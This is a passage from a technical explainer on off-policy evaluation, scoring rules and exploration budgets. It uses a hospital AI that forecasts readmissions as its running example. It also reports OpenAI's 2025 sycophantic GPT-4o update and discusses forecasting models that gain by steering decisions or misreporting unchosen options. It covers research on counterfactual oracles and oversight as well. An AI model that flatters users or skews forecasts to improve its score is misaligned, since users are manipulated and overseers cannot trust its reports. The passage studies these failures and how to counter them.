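A doubly robust estimate starts from the forecasts and uses the randomized cases to correct them. Writing f(x, a) for the AI's forecast for a patient under decision a, the formula is

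V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} × (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / pᵢ ]

The first term gives the 17.8%. The second adds up the AI's errors on the matching cases, with the same weights as before. In the low and high bands, these errors cancel. In the middle band, the AI predicted 200 readmissions among 1,000 uncalled patients, but there were 175. Each of the 25 excess predicted readmissions counts 20 times, which removes 500 from the total, or 1 percentage point, and lowers the estimate to 16.8%.

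The name comes from the fact that the estimate is right on average if either the forecasts or the propensities are right, a result discussed in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015). The hospital set the propensities itself, so even terrible forecasts would not bias the estimate, only make it less precise. This holds if the forecasts do not depend on the outcomes used to check them, which is another reason to store them before the draw.

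If the propensities are slightly wrong, good forecasts reduce the resulting error in the doubly robust estimate. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate what the readmission rate would be if it called nobody, and a software fault made patients miss the call with probability 0.055 instead of the recorded 0.05. Inverse propensity weighting would overstate the rate by a tenth of 17.2%, or about 1.7 percentage points. The doubly robust estimate would be off by a tenth of the AI's average error of 2.8 points, or about 0.3 points.

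Dudík and colleagues compared the three methods on nine public datasets where they knew every outcome. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case and tried to recover the true result. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimates had less random error than inverse propensity weighting. For the hospital, the doubly robust method would narrow the margin only slightly, from about 1.3 points to 1.2. Even with a perfect forecast of 20%, whether a particular patient is readmitted still depends a lot on chance, and the weights magnify that randomness.

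### Small propensities and clipped weights

This magnification is severe when propensities are very small. If the hospital had withheld calls with probability 0.001, about 50 patients would have gone without one, and each readmission among them would count 1,000 times. One extra readmission would raise the estimated readmission rate without calls by 2 percentage points.

Drawing evenly from many options causes the same problem. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend and evaluated a policy that chose among the ten best. Choosing randomly among ten items that already looked promising gave as accurate an estimate with 1,000 observations as choosing randomly among all 10,000 items did with 100,000. However, the narrower draw provides no evidence about the items it leaves out.

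A common remedy is to clip the weights, which in Bottou and colleagues' version means dropping every case whose weight exceeds a set maximum. This makes the estimate steadier but biased, because it no longer reflects the patients those cases represented. Suppose the hospital had given its frailest patients, who make up 4% of the total, a 0.001 probability of missing a call, and then dropped the few who missed one. The remaining patients might contribute 15.9 points to the estimated readmission rate without calls. The true rate could be anywhere from 15.9%, if none of the frail patients would be readmitted without calls, to 19.9%, if all of them would.

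If outcomes lie between 0 and M and the clipped weights average W, the clipped estimate is too low by between 0 and M × (1 − W), apart from sampling error. Bottou and colleagues report this gap separately from the sampling error because they have different remedies. Collecting more cases with the same draw reduces the sampling error but does little to narrow the gap. If the gap is large, the organization should change the draw so that neglected decisions happen more often.

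### A check on 22 million search pages

Bottou and colleagues tested such estimates on Bing's advertising system. An advertisement appears in the prominent space above the search results only if its score reaches a minimum called the reserve price. For each page in their experiment, they multiplied the reserve prices by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks, then reweighted the pages to estimate how many prominent advertisements, clicks and dollars per page the system would have produced with higher or lower reserve prices.

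To validate the estimates, they ran a second group of pages of equal size over the same five weeks, with reserves about 18% lower. The results closely matched the predictions from the reweighted data. This is strong evidence that the method works for a change well within the range the random numbers had covered. The uncertainty grew sharply outside that range.

The experiment included a control group with no randomization to measure any losses from randomizing. Randomizing slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements per page, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly from the control group's. The hospital could copy both checks. For example, it could run the manager's policy on a small random group of patients to see whether about 16.8% are readmitted.

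The Bing estimates deliberately left out any reaction from users or advertisers. The computer randomized each page separately, so one person might see high reserves on one search and low ones on the next. Such data cannot show whether people would learn to ignore advertisements if the reserves stayed low for a year.

### Claims that no draw can score

The hospital cannot test claims about a single patient, however many cases it randomizes. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) illustrates this limit with a trial patient named Alice. If the hospital's AI forecasts that 20% of patients like Alice will be readmitted without a call, the hospital can check that forecast against the patients who weren't called, but it has no way to check a later claim that the call kept Alice herself at home.

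*Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) points out that choosing a treatment generally relies on averages for similar patients. The hospital can therefore decide whom to call without knowing what would have happened to Alice, but it should not accept a count of "patients saved" that the AI compiled case by case.

The averages also leave open what share of patients the call harms, meaning those readmitted with it who would have stayed home without it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range that the data allow. Applied to the hospital's overall rates, and ignoring sampling error, the range runs from

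max(0, 15% − 17.2%) = 0% to min(15%, 100% − 17.2%) = 15%.

At one extreme, the call harms nobody and helps 2.2% of patients. At the other, the call causes every readmission that follows it, helping 17.2% of patients and harming 15%. The second possibility is far-fetched, but we judge that from what we know about phone calls, not from the trial.

Kallus shows that dividing people into groups can narrow the range. The three risk bands do not narrow it, because the call does not raise readmissions in any band and the two readmission rates add up to less than 100% in every band, even the high one (33% and 35%). A group in which calls raised readmissions from 10% to 14% would be more informative, because the call must harm at least 4% of its members.

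Randomization also doesn't help score outcomes that nobody measures. The hospital measures readmissions, so a patient who dies at home counts as a success. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The company ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days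 later.

The A/B test may well have correctly measured what it was meant to measure. People often like flattery, so a flattering model can earn good ratings, and a larger test would only have confirmed this more precisely. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so the test partly rewarded the model for what its training had encouraged. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

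OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release based on testers' concerns, even when the A/B results look good. The hospital could similarly record deaths as well as readmissions, and ask nurses and patients about harms that neither figure would show.

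## Why an AI scored only on the option taken can gain by misleading

So far, the hospital has used scores only to judge its AI. If it also used them to pay a forecaster or train a model, the scoring could encourage false forecasts when the forecaster or model predicts the results of several options but is scored only on the one chosen.

### Talking down the better developer

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who must hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants the one more likely to finish a project on time. Experts take turns revising a shared forecast for each developer and earn money for making it more accurate. When one expert arrives, the forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, but the expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

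Suppose the manager pays $1,000 times the reduction in squared error. Let y be 1 if the developer finishes on time and 0 if not. An expert who changes a forecast from r to p earns

$1,000 × [(y − r)² − (y − p)²],

and if the true chance is q, this averages

$1,000 × [(q − r)² − (q − p)²].

The average is highest when p = q, but the expert can still gain by lying about the candidate who isn't hired. Raising A's forecast from 60% to 70% earns $10 on average, but only if the manager hires A. If both forecasts are honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If the expert also lowers B's forecast to 65%, the manager hires A and the expert earns $10 on average. Nobody finds out that B's forecast was false, because B never does the work.

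The squared-error formula is a strictly proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true belief gives a higher expected score than any other report. A rule is merely proper if honesty does at least as well as lying. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate. The manager's formula is strictly proper for either developer alone, but it fails here because the forecasts also determine which forecast is scored.

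A forecaster can also gain by steering the decision maker toward the option that is easiest to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster averages −0.69 on the first option and −0.56 on the second, because the second option's outcome is less uncertain. A forecaster who claims that the better option succeeds only 20% of the time gets the decision maker to choose the worse one, and so receives the higher average score.

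### Why every option needs some chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts for all the options only if the decision maker has some chance of taking each one, which is the full-support requirement again.

Suppose the manager will never hire B, and two experts agree about A but disagree about B. The score can depend only on the forecasts and on what happens with A, so both experts expect the same score from any given set of forecasts. Under a strictly proper rule, each expert would have to expect a higher score from their own honest forecasts than from the other's. That can't be true of both, so at least one expert has nothing to lose by giving the other's forecasts.

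If every option has some chance, the solution is to divide the score by that chance. Let dₐ be the probability of taking option a, and let sₐ be the expected score for its forecast under an ordinary strictly proper rule. The expert's total expected score is then

Σ dₐ × (sₐ / dₐ) = Σ sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing them. This leaves one ordinary score per option, and the expert maximizes each by reporting honestly. Inverse propensity weighting uses the same weights, which made the hospital's estimates correct on average.

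Suppose the manager hires the developer with the lower forecast 10% of the time. The table shows what the expert can expect to earn.

| How the manager hires and pays | Honest forecasts | B lowered to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the higher forecast | $0 | $10 |
| Hires the lower forecast 10% of the time, same payments | $1 | $6.75 |
| Same, with payments divided by the chance of hiring | $10 | −$12.50 |

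Randomizing alone is not enough, because the lie about B now costs the expert money only when B gets the job, which happens 10% of the time. Dividing the expert's score by 0.1 in those cases restores the full penalty on average.

The guarantee covers experts who care only about the average payment for their current forecast. An expert who can return later might still mislead the others and then earn money by correcting them.

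### The price of small chances

If the manager hires A only 1% of the time, any payment for A's forecast has to be 100 times as large. Instead of gaining $70 if A finishes on time and losing $130 if A is late, the honest expert gains $7,000 or owes $13,000. The average is still $10, because 99% of the time A doesn't get the job and nobody pays anything. If the chance of hiring A is 0.1%, the amounts are $70,000 and $130,000. The worst-case payment grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

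The manager can also start from a budget. Chen and colleagues divide the largest unscaled payment an option could require by the budget to get the smallest probability of choosing that option that the decision maker can afford. With $7,000 to spend, the manager must hire A at least 1% of the time, and with $700, at least 10%. The preferred developer gets the remaining probability.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a version in which experts buy contracts that pay one divided by the option's probability of being chosen. The purchase price is the most an expert can lose, so no one can owe more later. Experts don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero.

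That trust may be hard to earn. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to sometimes hire the slower developer is "simply not credible". A hospital is in a better position, because it makes thousands of similar decisions and can leave the draw to a computer. But if it trains a model on the weighted scores, small chances still make the training signal erratic, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data.

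### What carries over to trained models

Unlike an expert who lies about B for money, an AI model may have no motive to mislead, but part of the theorem still applies to it. If the hospital never withholds a call, two models that differ only in their forecasts of what happens without a call will get identical scores. Training therefore can't favor the accurate one, even if neither tends to mislead.

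Random selection addresses this lack of evidence. In one version, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, people label a small random share of an AI's cases, and the AI trains on those cases as it continues to work. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 post by Wei Dai, quotes Christiano's argument for it. The selection happens only after the AI has made its decision, so if the AI cannot predict the selection, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest. Good behavior on the sample should therefore mean good behavior in general, whatever the model is trying to do, although a small sample can easily miss a rare failure.

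Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply the same idea to an AI that only answers questions, known as an oracle. They worry that it might choose answers for their effect on readers. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against what happened. The oracle's reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

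where o is the answer, F is the quantity it forecasts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network trained only on hidden forecasts, so it learned to forecast what would have happened without publication. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Similarly, the hospital wants a forecast of the readmissions that would happen without a call.

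Hiding an answer is not always enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. For the same reason, hiding the hospital AI's forecast does not replace withholding the call. The design can also fail if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first may then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer.

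*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the AI's model of the world. This withholds nothing from real users, but the forecasts can be no better than that model.

### When a model would respond to its score

Whether a model would steer decisions to improve its score depends on how developers produce it. Ordinary training on past records moves each forecast toward the recorded outcome, and the forecast cannot change a choice somebody already made. Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. A model might learn to search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might start to steer once its forecasts affect decisions. Developers might also build several models and keep the one that scores best. If the scores cover only the options taken, this selection could unintentionally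 favor a model that pushes people toward predictable options.

Hudson also ran experiments in which training deliberately rewarded models for their influence on the choice. Each model forecast the results of eight options, and a simulated user was more likely to choose options with better forecasts. The models became more accurate about the chosen options as training continued. Their accuracy across all options improved early on, then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving at about the same point. The experiments show that the incentive can shape a model if training exposes the model to it, but they are not evidence that ordinary training does so.

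Random selection does not fully settle what the model's motives are either. Dai warns that training might produce a model that pursues something other than its score on the current case. Commenters on the post broadly agreed that most common training methods reward performance only within each case, but they were less sure that a model trained this way would optimize only for the current case.

A related problem arises when a forecast directly affects the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules can then reward forecasters for manipulating events, since nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. Chan proposes a class of rules that removes this incentive in a simple model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) develops rules for yes-or-no forecasts that can make the remaining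 inaccuracy as small as desired.

### The dispute over decision markets

Markets that guide decisions can go wrong even if no trader lies. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, in which voters would choose goals and betting markets would choose policies to achieve them. Traders bet on how well each policy would work, and those who bet on a rejected policy get their money back. Their bets therefore reflect what tends to happen when the government adopts a policy, which can differ from what the policy causes.

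In 2025 the blogger Dynomight illustrated this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59% probability, or always lands tails. When trading closes, the organizers flip the coin whose contracts have the higher price. Each of those contracts pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. A day before the close, the organizers reveal whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

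Before the reveal, A is more likely to land heads, yet an early trader should pay nearly $1 for B. If B always lands heads, the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse after the reveal, the organizers will flip A, and the trader will get a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran this market, traders did bid B far above A.

The prices were right by the close, but in a second version they can stay wrong until the end. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that the organizers reveal B's type. Until the organizers reveal it, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizers flip B even though A was the better choice.

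Hanson accepts both results in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), but attributes them to the order of events. In both versions, traders set prices, then new information arrives, and then the organizers decide. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade and announcing a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, each market could include the option of waiting. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept, since this does less harm than adopting bad ones at random.

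A reader replied that bets would need to count only when the decision was random. Suppose that in the first version of the coin example, the organizers ignore the prices 5% of the time and choose a coin at random. B's fair price falls only from $1 to about 98 cents, because most bets that count still come from cases where the organizers followed the prices. If only bets from the random cases count, the fair price is 59 cents, which is correct. Dividing each gain or loss by the coin's chance of being flipped, as Chen and colleagues do, also gives 59 cents. However, an always-tails B has only a 2.5% chance of being flipped, so traders lose 40 times what they paid if it is.

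In 2026 one critic argued that neither kind of randomization fixes futarchy. If all bets count, randomizing a small share of decisions barely changes the prices, as the 98 cents shows. If only bets on randomized decisions count, manipulation becomes cheap. Suppose two companies compete for a government contract, and officials choose by coin flip 1% of the time and otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A company that pushes up its own price wins the contract through the market in about 79% of cases, but its bets count in only 0.5%. It could lose 158 times the contract's value each time its bets count and still break even on average. Honest traders have little reason to correct the price, because they must tie up money in bets that will almost always be refunded.

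The critic's objection to small random shares is right when all bets count equally. The manipulation problem is also real, but multiplying the stakes by 200 would restore the full expected cost of a false bid. Traders would then need far more money to cover possible losses, though they might insure against these with lottery tickets that pay only in the random cases. If only random cases count, acting on a price need not distort it, contrary to the critic's argument, because the draw is unrelated to anything else the traders know.

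A hospital could face the same kind of manipulation if it paid an AI vendor for every call the AI recommended. If the hospital randomized only a tiny share of decisions and used no weighting, the vendor would lose little by exaggerating what the calls achieve.

### Rewards that don't require taking the worse option

One alternative is to ask the AI only for a recommendation and always follow it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that this scheme can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest forecast of its expected value. It can't also strictly reward honest forecasts of other details, such as the probability of a particular outcome, without sometimes encouraging a bad recommendation.

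Their solution amounts to selling the expert shares in the result. Owning shares makes the expert want the best option, and the number bought at each price reveals what the expert thinks they are worth. In a simple version, the expert forecasts a value m, the actual value is v, and the reward is

m × v − m²/2.

If the recommended option's true average is μ, the best forecast is m = μ, which gives an average score of μ²/2. As long as values are positive, the best option gives the highest score. Suppose the hospital's AI correctly estimates that 85% of patients stay out of hospital with a call and 80% without one. Its average score is 0.361 if it recommends the call and 0.320 if it recommends no call.

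This gives the AI a reason to recommend the better option, but the hospital still can't check the 80%. The hospital must also put a value on every outcome that matters, which Hudson considers difficult in general. If several experts take part, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of them bet that the project will fail, since that would reward bad advice.

Another approach is to score forecasts against something the decision maker already knows. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe a company that is choosing between two product lines and has its own imperfect evidence about which will succeed. Experts forecast what that evidence shows, and the company scores them on it. The experts' payment no longer depends on which product the company launches, so the company can always choose the more promising one.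 In a simulation with three learning programs, the company eventually chose as well as if it had seen all the programs' information directly.

The evidence must be related to the real outcome but independent of the experts' information, and nobody may leak it. For example, the hospital could have a panel of nurses privately judge which patients need a call, and score the AI on how well it forecasts their judgments. But if the nurses overestimate what calls achieve, the AI would score higher by repeating their mistake than by being right.

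Hudson proposes having two models compete, with each scored on how much more accurate it is than the other. Steering the user toward a predictable option no longer helps, because it makes both models more accurate by the same amount. If one model understates how good the best option is, the other can forecast it honestly, get the user to choose it, and win. In the experiments with eight options, models trained this way stayed accurate across all options, and the user's results kept improving. The proof assumes that both models know the true probabilities, and it shows only that they have no reason to lie about options the user never takes. To reward honesty about those options, the user must sometimes take them at random, but the random choice can exclude any option that would be unacceptably bad.

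## How much precision an exploration budget buys

A larger exploration share makes the hospital's estimate more precise, but it also causes more readmissions if the calls work. The hospital can estimate both effects before it starts.

### The price of a narrower margin

Let N be the number of patients, ε the exploration share and Δ the benefit that each uncalled patient forgoes, measured as a fall in the risk of readmission. The expected loss is

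L = ε × N × Δ.

If a call lowers the risk of readmission by 5 percentage points, as the AI predicts, withholding 5% of 50,000 calls would lead to 0.05 × 50,000 × 0.05 = 125 extra readmissions.

The variance of the estimated effect, which is the square of its standard error, is

V = σ₀² / (εN) + σ₁² / ((1 − ε)N),

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the outcome without and with a call. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so σ₀² is 0.16 and σ₁² is 0.1275. When ε is small, nearly everyone gets a call and the second term is tiny. The variance is then roughly σ₀² divided by the number of patients who miss a call.

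| Exploration share | Patients not called | Extra readmissions | 95% margin | Loss × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 25 | ± 3.5 points | 0.0081 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 125 | ± 1.6 points | 0.0083 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 500 | ± 0.9 points | 0.0096 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 1,250 | ± 0.7 points | 0.0144 |

With a 1% share, the hospital could probably tell a 5-point benefit from no benefit, but not from a 2.2-point benefit. A 5% share would usually be enough to tell those two benefits apart.

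The last column barely changes for small shares because

L × V ≈ εNΔ × σ₀² / (εN) = Δσ₀²,

which is 0.008 here. Halving the margin means cutting the variance to a quarter, so it costs four times as many readmissions. Large shares are a worse bargain still, because the group that gets calls also starts to shrink. Going from 20% to 50% causes 750 more readmissions and narrows the margin by only 0.2 points.

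The total harm needed to reach a given margin is also about the same however many patients there are. A hospital group ten times the size could get the same 1.6-point margin with a share of 0.5%, but it would still leave about 2,500 patients uncalled and cause about 125 extra readmissions. The advantage of size is that the organization gets its evidence sooner or with a smaller share. Whether the harm is worth accepting depends partly on how many future patients will benefit from the answer.

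The table's figures are right only if the AI's estimate of the benefit is right. If a call lowers the risk by only 2.2 points, a 5% share causes 55 extra readmissions instead of 125, and if calls do nothing, it causes none. The hospital can't know the exact number until it has run the trial. Using the AI's estimate gives a cautious figure unless that estimate is too low.

### Why the same budget may buy less

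Readmissions are common, which makes them fairly easy to study. Suppose the AI also predicts that a call lowers the risk of death within 30 days from 1% to 0.8%. With 2,500 uncalled patients, the margin of error on that effect is 0.4 points, twice the effect. Cutting the margin to 0.2 points would require withholding calls from nearly 12,000 patients. If the prediction were correct, calls would have prevented about 24 deaths among them, and the trial would still have only an even chance of detecting the effect.

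Splitting the patients into k equal groups makes the margin in each about √k times as wide, and the margin on a difference between groups is wider still. If the hospital wants to know whether calls help older patients more than younger ones, and each group is half the total, the margin on the difference is about 3.2 points, twice the margin on the overall effect. Detecting a difference between the groups therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

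Testing many claims at once, like testing many risk bands, requires a stricter standard for each. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 20 claims at about 5%, the hospital would test each claim at the 99.75% level instead of 95%. That widens the 1.6-point margin to about 2.5 points, and narrowing it back to 1.6 points would take about 2.4 times as many uncalled patients.

If the 20 claims concern different results of the same call, such as readmissions, falls and missed tablets, the hospital can test them all with the same uncalled patients. Claims about different actions require more random decisions because each action needs its own cases. If the hospital spread 2,500 random decisions over ten possible actions, it would have only 250 patients for each.

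An exploration budget is less informative when the AI is updated often and outcomes are slow to appear. If the hospital replaces its AI every three months, a 5% share leaves 625 uncalled patients per version, which gives a margin of 3.2 points for each. If the outcome is survival after a year, the first results will arrive four versions later.

Older data can still help evaluate a new version of the AI, because what happens to patients who get no call doesn't depend on which AI forecast it. The hospital can give the new version the stored records of earlier randomized patients and score its forecasts against their outcomes. This works as long as the new version did not train on those outcomes and neither the patients nor the calls have changed much.

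### Shifting patients to the better option

The hospital can reduce the harm by withholding fewer calls as evidence accumulates that they help. This is called adaptive allocation, because earlier results change the probabilities of later decisions. If the hospital withholds 5% of calls in January and halves the share every month, about 417 patients miss a call over the year instead of 2,500, and the extra readmissions fall from 125 to about 21. However, the margin of error widens from 1.6 points to 3.9.

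The loss times the variance is still about 0.008, so the hospital has caused less harm but obtained proportionally less evidence. By July, only about three patients a month go without a call, so the hospital would have almost no chance of noticing if the calls stopped working in the autumn.

The estimate is also harder to interpret. Half of the uncalled patients left hospital in January, when more people may have been seriously ill. Comparing them with everyone who got a call during the year would confuse the effect of the call with that of the season. The hospital can avoid this by comparing patients within each month or weighting them by the recorded propensities, but either method makes the estimate less precise.

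Adaptive allocation can improve precision when one option's results vary more than another's. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, measure precision by adding up the variances of the estimated averages for all the options. With N cases in all, the total is smallest when each option's number of cases is proportional to its standard deviation σᵢ. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives a total of

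(Σσᵢ)² / N,

compared with KΣσᵢ² / N when K options get equal numbers.

For the hospital, the two totals are 0.573/N and 0.575/N, so Neyman allocation would gain almost nothing over an even split. If one option's outcomes had four times the standard deviation of the other's, Neyman allocation would cut the total by about a quarter. An organization rarely knows these standard deviations beforehand, but Lin and colleagues show that it can estimate them in a small, evenly split pilot and still get more precision overall than from an even split, even without an enormous sample.

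That result concerns precision alone. Neyman allocation might assign more people to the worse option if its results vary more, as it would here.

### A limit on adaptive designs

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove a limit on how much evidence an adaptive rule can get from a given amount of harm. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one chosen. The harm is called regret, the expected shortfall compared with taking the best option every time.

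For two options, any rule π for choosing between them in n cases and any estimate Δ̂ of the difference between their average results,

max over ν of [ e_ν(n, Δ̂) × √R_ν(n, π) ] = Ω(1).

Here, ν is a possible pair of outcome distributions, e is the expected size of the estimate's error, and R is the regret. Ω(1) means the product stays above some positive constant however large n becomes. The hospital's fixed share follows the same pattern, since its standard error times the square root of its loss is about 0.09 for any small share.

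The proof in the *Online Appendix for “Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design”* compares two possible worlds that differ only in the results of the worse option. For the hospital, 20% of uncalled patients might return in the first world and 21% in the second, while 15% of called patients return in both, so calling more patients can't help the hospital tell which world it is in. It would need about 6,400 uncalled patients to put the two rates two standard errors apart, and in the first world, not calling them would lead to 320 extra readmissions. A clever rule can change when the hospital withholds those calls, but the hospital still has to withhold roughly that many.

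The bound rules out a design that keeps regret low and still measures the difference precisely in every case. It ignores constant factors, so a better design might still halve the hospital's regret. It also describes the hardest case for each design, and other cases may be easier.

Simchi-Levi and Wang also give a method that comes within logarithmic factors of the bound. It first identifies the better option, then keeps taking the worse one with a probability proportional to 1/tᵅ, where t is the number of cases so far. Apart from those factors, regret grows no faster than n¹⁻ᵅ, and the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(n¹⁻ᵅ). With α = 0, the probability stays constant and regret grows in proportion to the number of cases, as in a fixed trial. With α = 1, regret grows very slowly, but the guarantee on the error no longer improves with more cases. With α = 0.5, a trial with 10,000 times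 as many cases has about 100 times the regret and a tenth of the error.

In their simulations, a fixed trial with an even split gave the most precise estimates, but its regret grew steadily. UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit program, had the least regret. It chooses whichever option has the highest plausible value, so it soon mostly stops choosing one that looks worse and cannot guarantee an accurate estimate of the difference between the two.

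### How later work extends the bound

The original bound assumes the difference between the options has a fixed size and doesn't show how regret grows with the number of options. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, remove the fixed-size assumption and show that with K options the lower bound rises in proportion to √K. For the same error, regret in the hardest case is therefore proportional to K, so comparing eight options incurs about four times as much regret as comparing two.

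Zhang and Wang also allow one person's treatment to affect another's outcome. For example, a call to one resident of a care home might help a neighbor. Thirty people with two options each can receive more than a billion combinations of treatments. Zhang and Wang therefore group similar combinations, for instance by whether most of a person's neighbors got a call, and K becomes the number of groups. A simple design achieves the best possible trade-off, apart from logarithmic factors. It tries every group equally often for a set period and then switches to a program that minimizes regret. A hospital that did this would get no further evidence if the benefit of calls changed after the switch.

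Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, prove that the same bound holds even when results can shift arbitrarily from one round to the next. Improving precision as fast as possible then makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their method follows a regret-minimizing program but makes a small, gradually shrinking share of choices uniformly at random. With enough data, its margins of error remain valid however often someone checks them, so a hospital could look at the results every week and stop when they were precise enough. Repeatedly checking ordinary 95% margins, by contrast, raises the risk of a false alarm.

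Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. In *Beyond ATE*, Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025) study how well a trial can estimate effects that differ between types of patients, and derive a limit for each situation instead of only the hardest one. They find that in most situations a trial can be both more accurate and less harmful than one designed for the worst case. Neither a fixed trial nor a program that only minimizes regret does as well as possible. Their method divides patients into groups and rules out the worse option in each group as evidence accumulates, with a setting that controls how much loss the trial accepts for more precision.

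They also prove that, whatever that setting, the policy chosen at the end of the trial has the lowest achievable loss when everyone starts using it. This is possible because deciding which option is better usually takes less evidence than measuring how much better it is. A hospital that only wants to know whether to call can therefore stop early, but one that wants to test the AI's claim of 5 points needs to measure the difference.

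More detailed records can also improve the tradeoff between precision and regret. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) considers decisions that combine several actions, such as placing several advertisements on one page. Recording the clicks on each advertisement, instead of only the page's total, gives a more accurate estimate for about the same regret.

Exploration also takes time. A hospital can leave 2,500 patients uncalled over one year or over five, with the same total harm. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) shows that, in very large populations, adjusting one setting in a standard bandit algorithm is enough to reach any of the best available combinations of duration and total regret.

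### Uniform exploration and later questions

The bound applies to estimates of the differences between options, but an organization that wants to evaluate other policies later also needs records with full support. In their 2018 comparison, Bietti and colleagues tested how well the logs of different learning programs served this purpose. They used each program's logs to estimate the error rate of a policy that chooses uniformly at random, which they knew to be 1 − 1/K when there are K options and one is correct.

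The most accurate estimates came from programs that explored uniformly, such as ε-greedy, which picks an option at random in a fixed share of cases and otherwise picks the one predicted to be best. Its advantage was clearest on datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Programs that explored more selectively gave some options no chance of being chosen, so their logs produced biased estimates. The test somewhat favors uniform exploration because the policy being evaluated was itself uniform, but Bietti and colleagues chose that policy as a proxy for how well the logs could be used to evaluate any policy.

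Uniform exploration made the decisions worse. In one comparison on 330 datasets, the best algorithm had 68 more significant wins than significant losses against ε-greedy, which explores uniformly. These algorithms are now old, but the trade-off still applies.

### Measured and simulated costs

Exploration can do very little harm. In the Bing advertising experiment, randomizing the reserve prices made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. At the hospital, a 5% exploration share would raise readmissions by 1.7%, from 7,500 to 7,625.

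In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of exploration in a simulation of debt collection with a million loans. The simulated lender chooses how to contact each borrower (text, app message, phone or home visit) and how large a discount to offer, and it made both choices at random in 8% of decisions. This lowered its score, roughly the money recovered within nine months after the initial discount, by $1.66 per decision (0.57%) in one version of the simulation and $1.41 (0.49%) in another. The score leaves out the cost of contacting people and the effect on borrowers, and Prado and colleagues warn that the reduction is not the full economic cost of exploration. They also did not fit the simulation to any real lender's loans.

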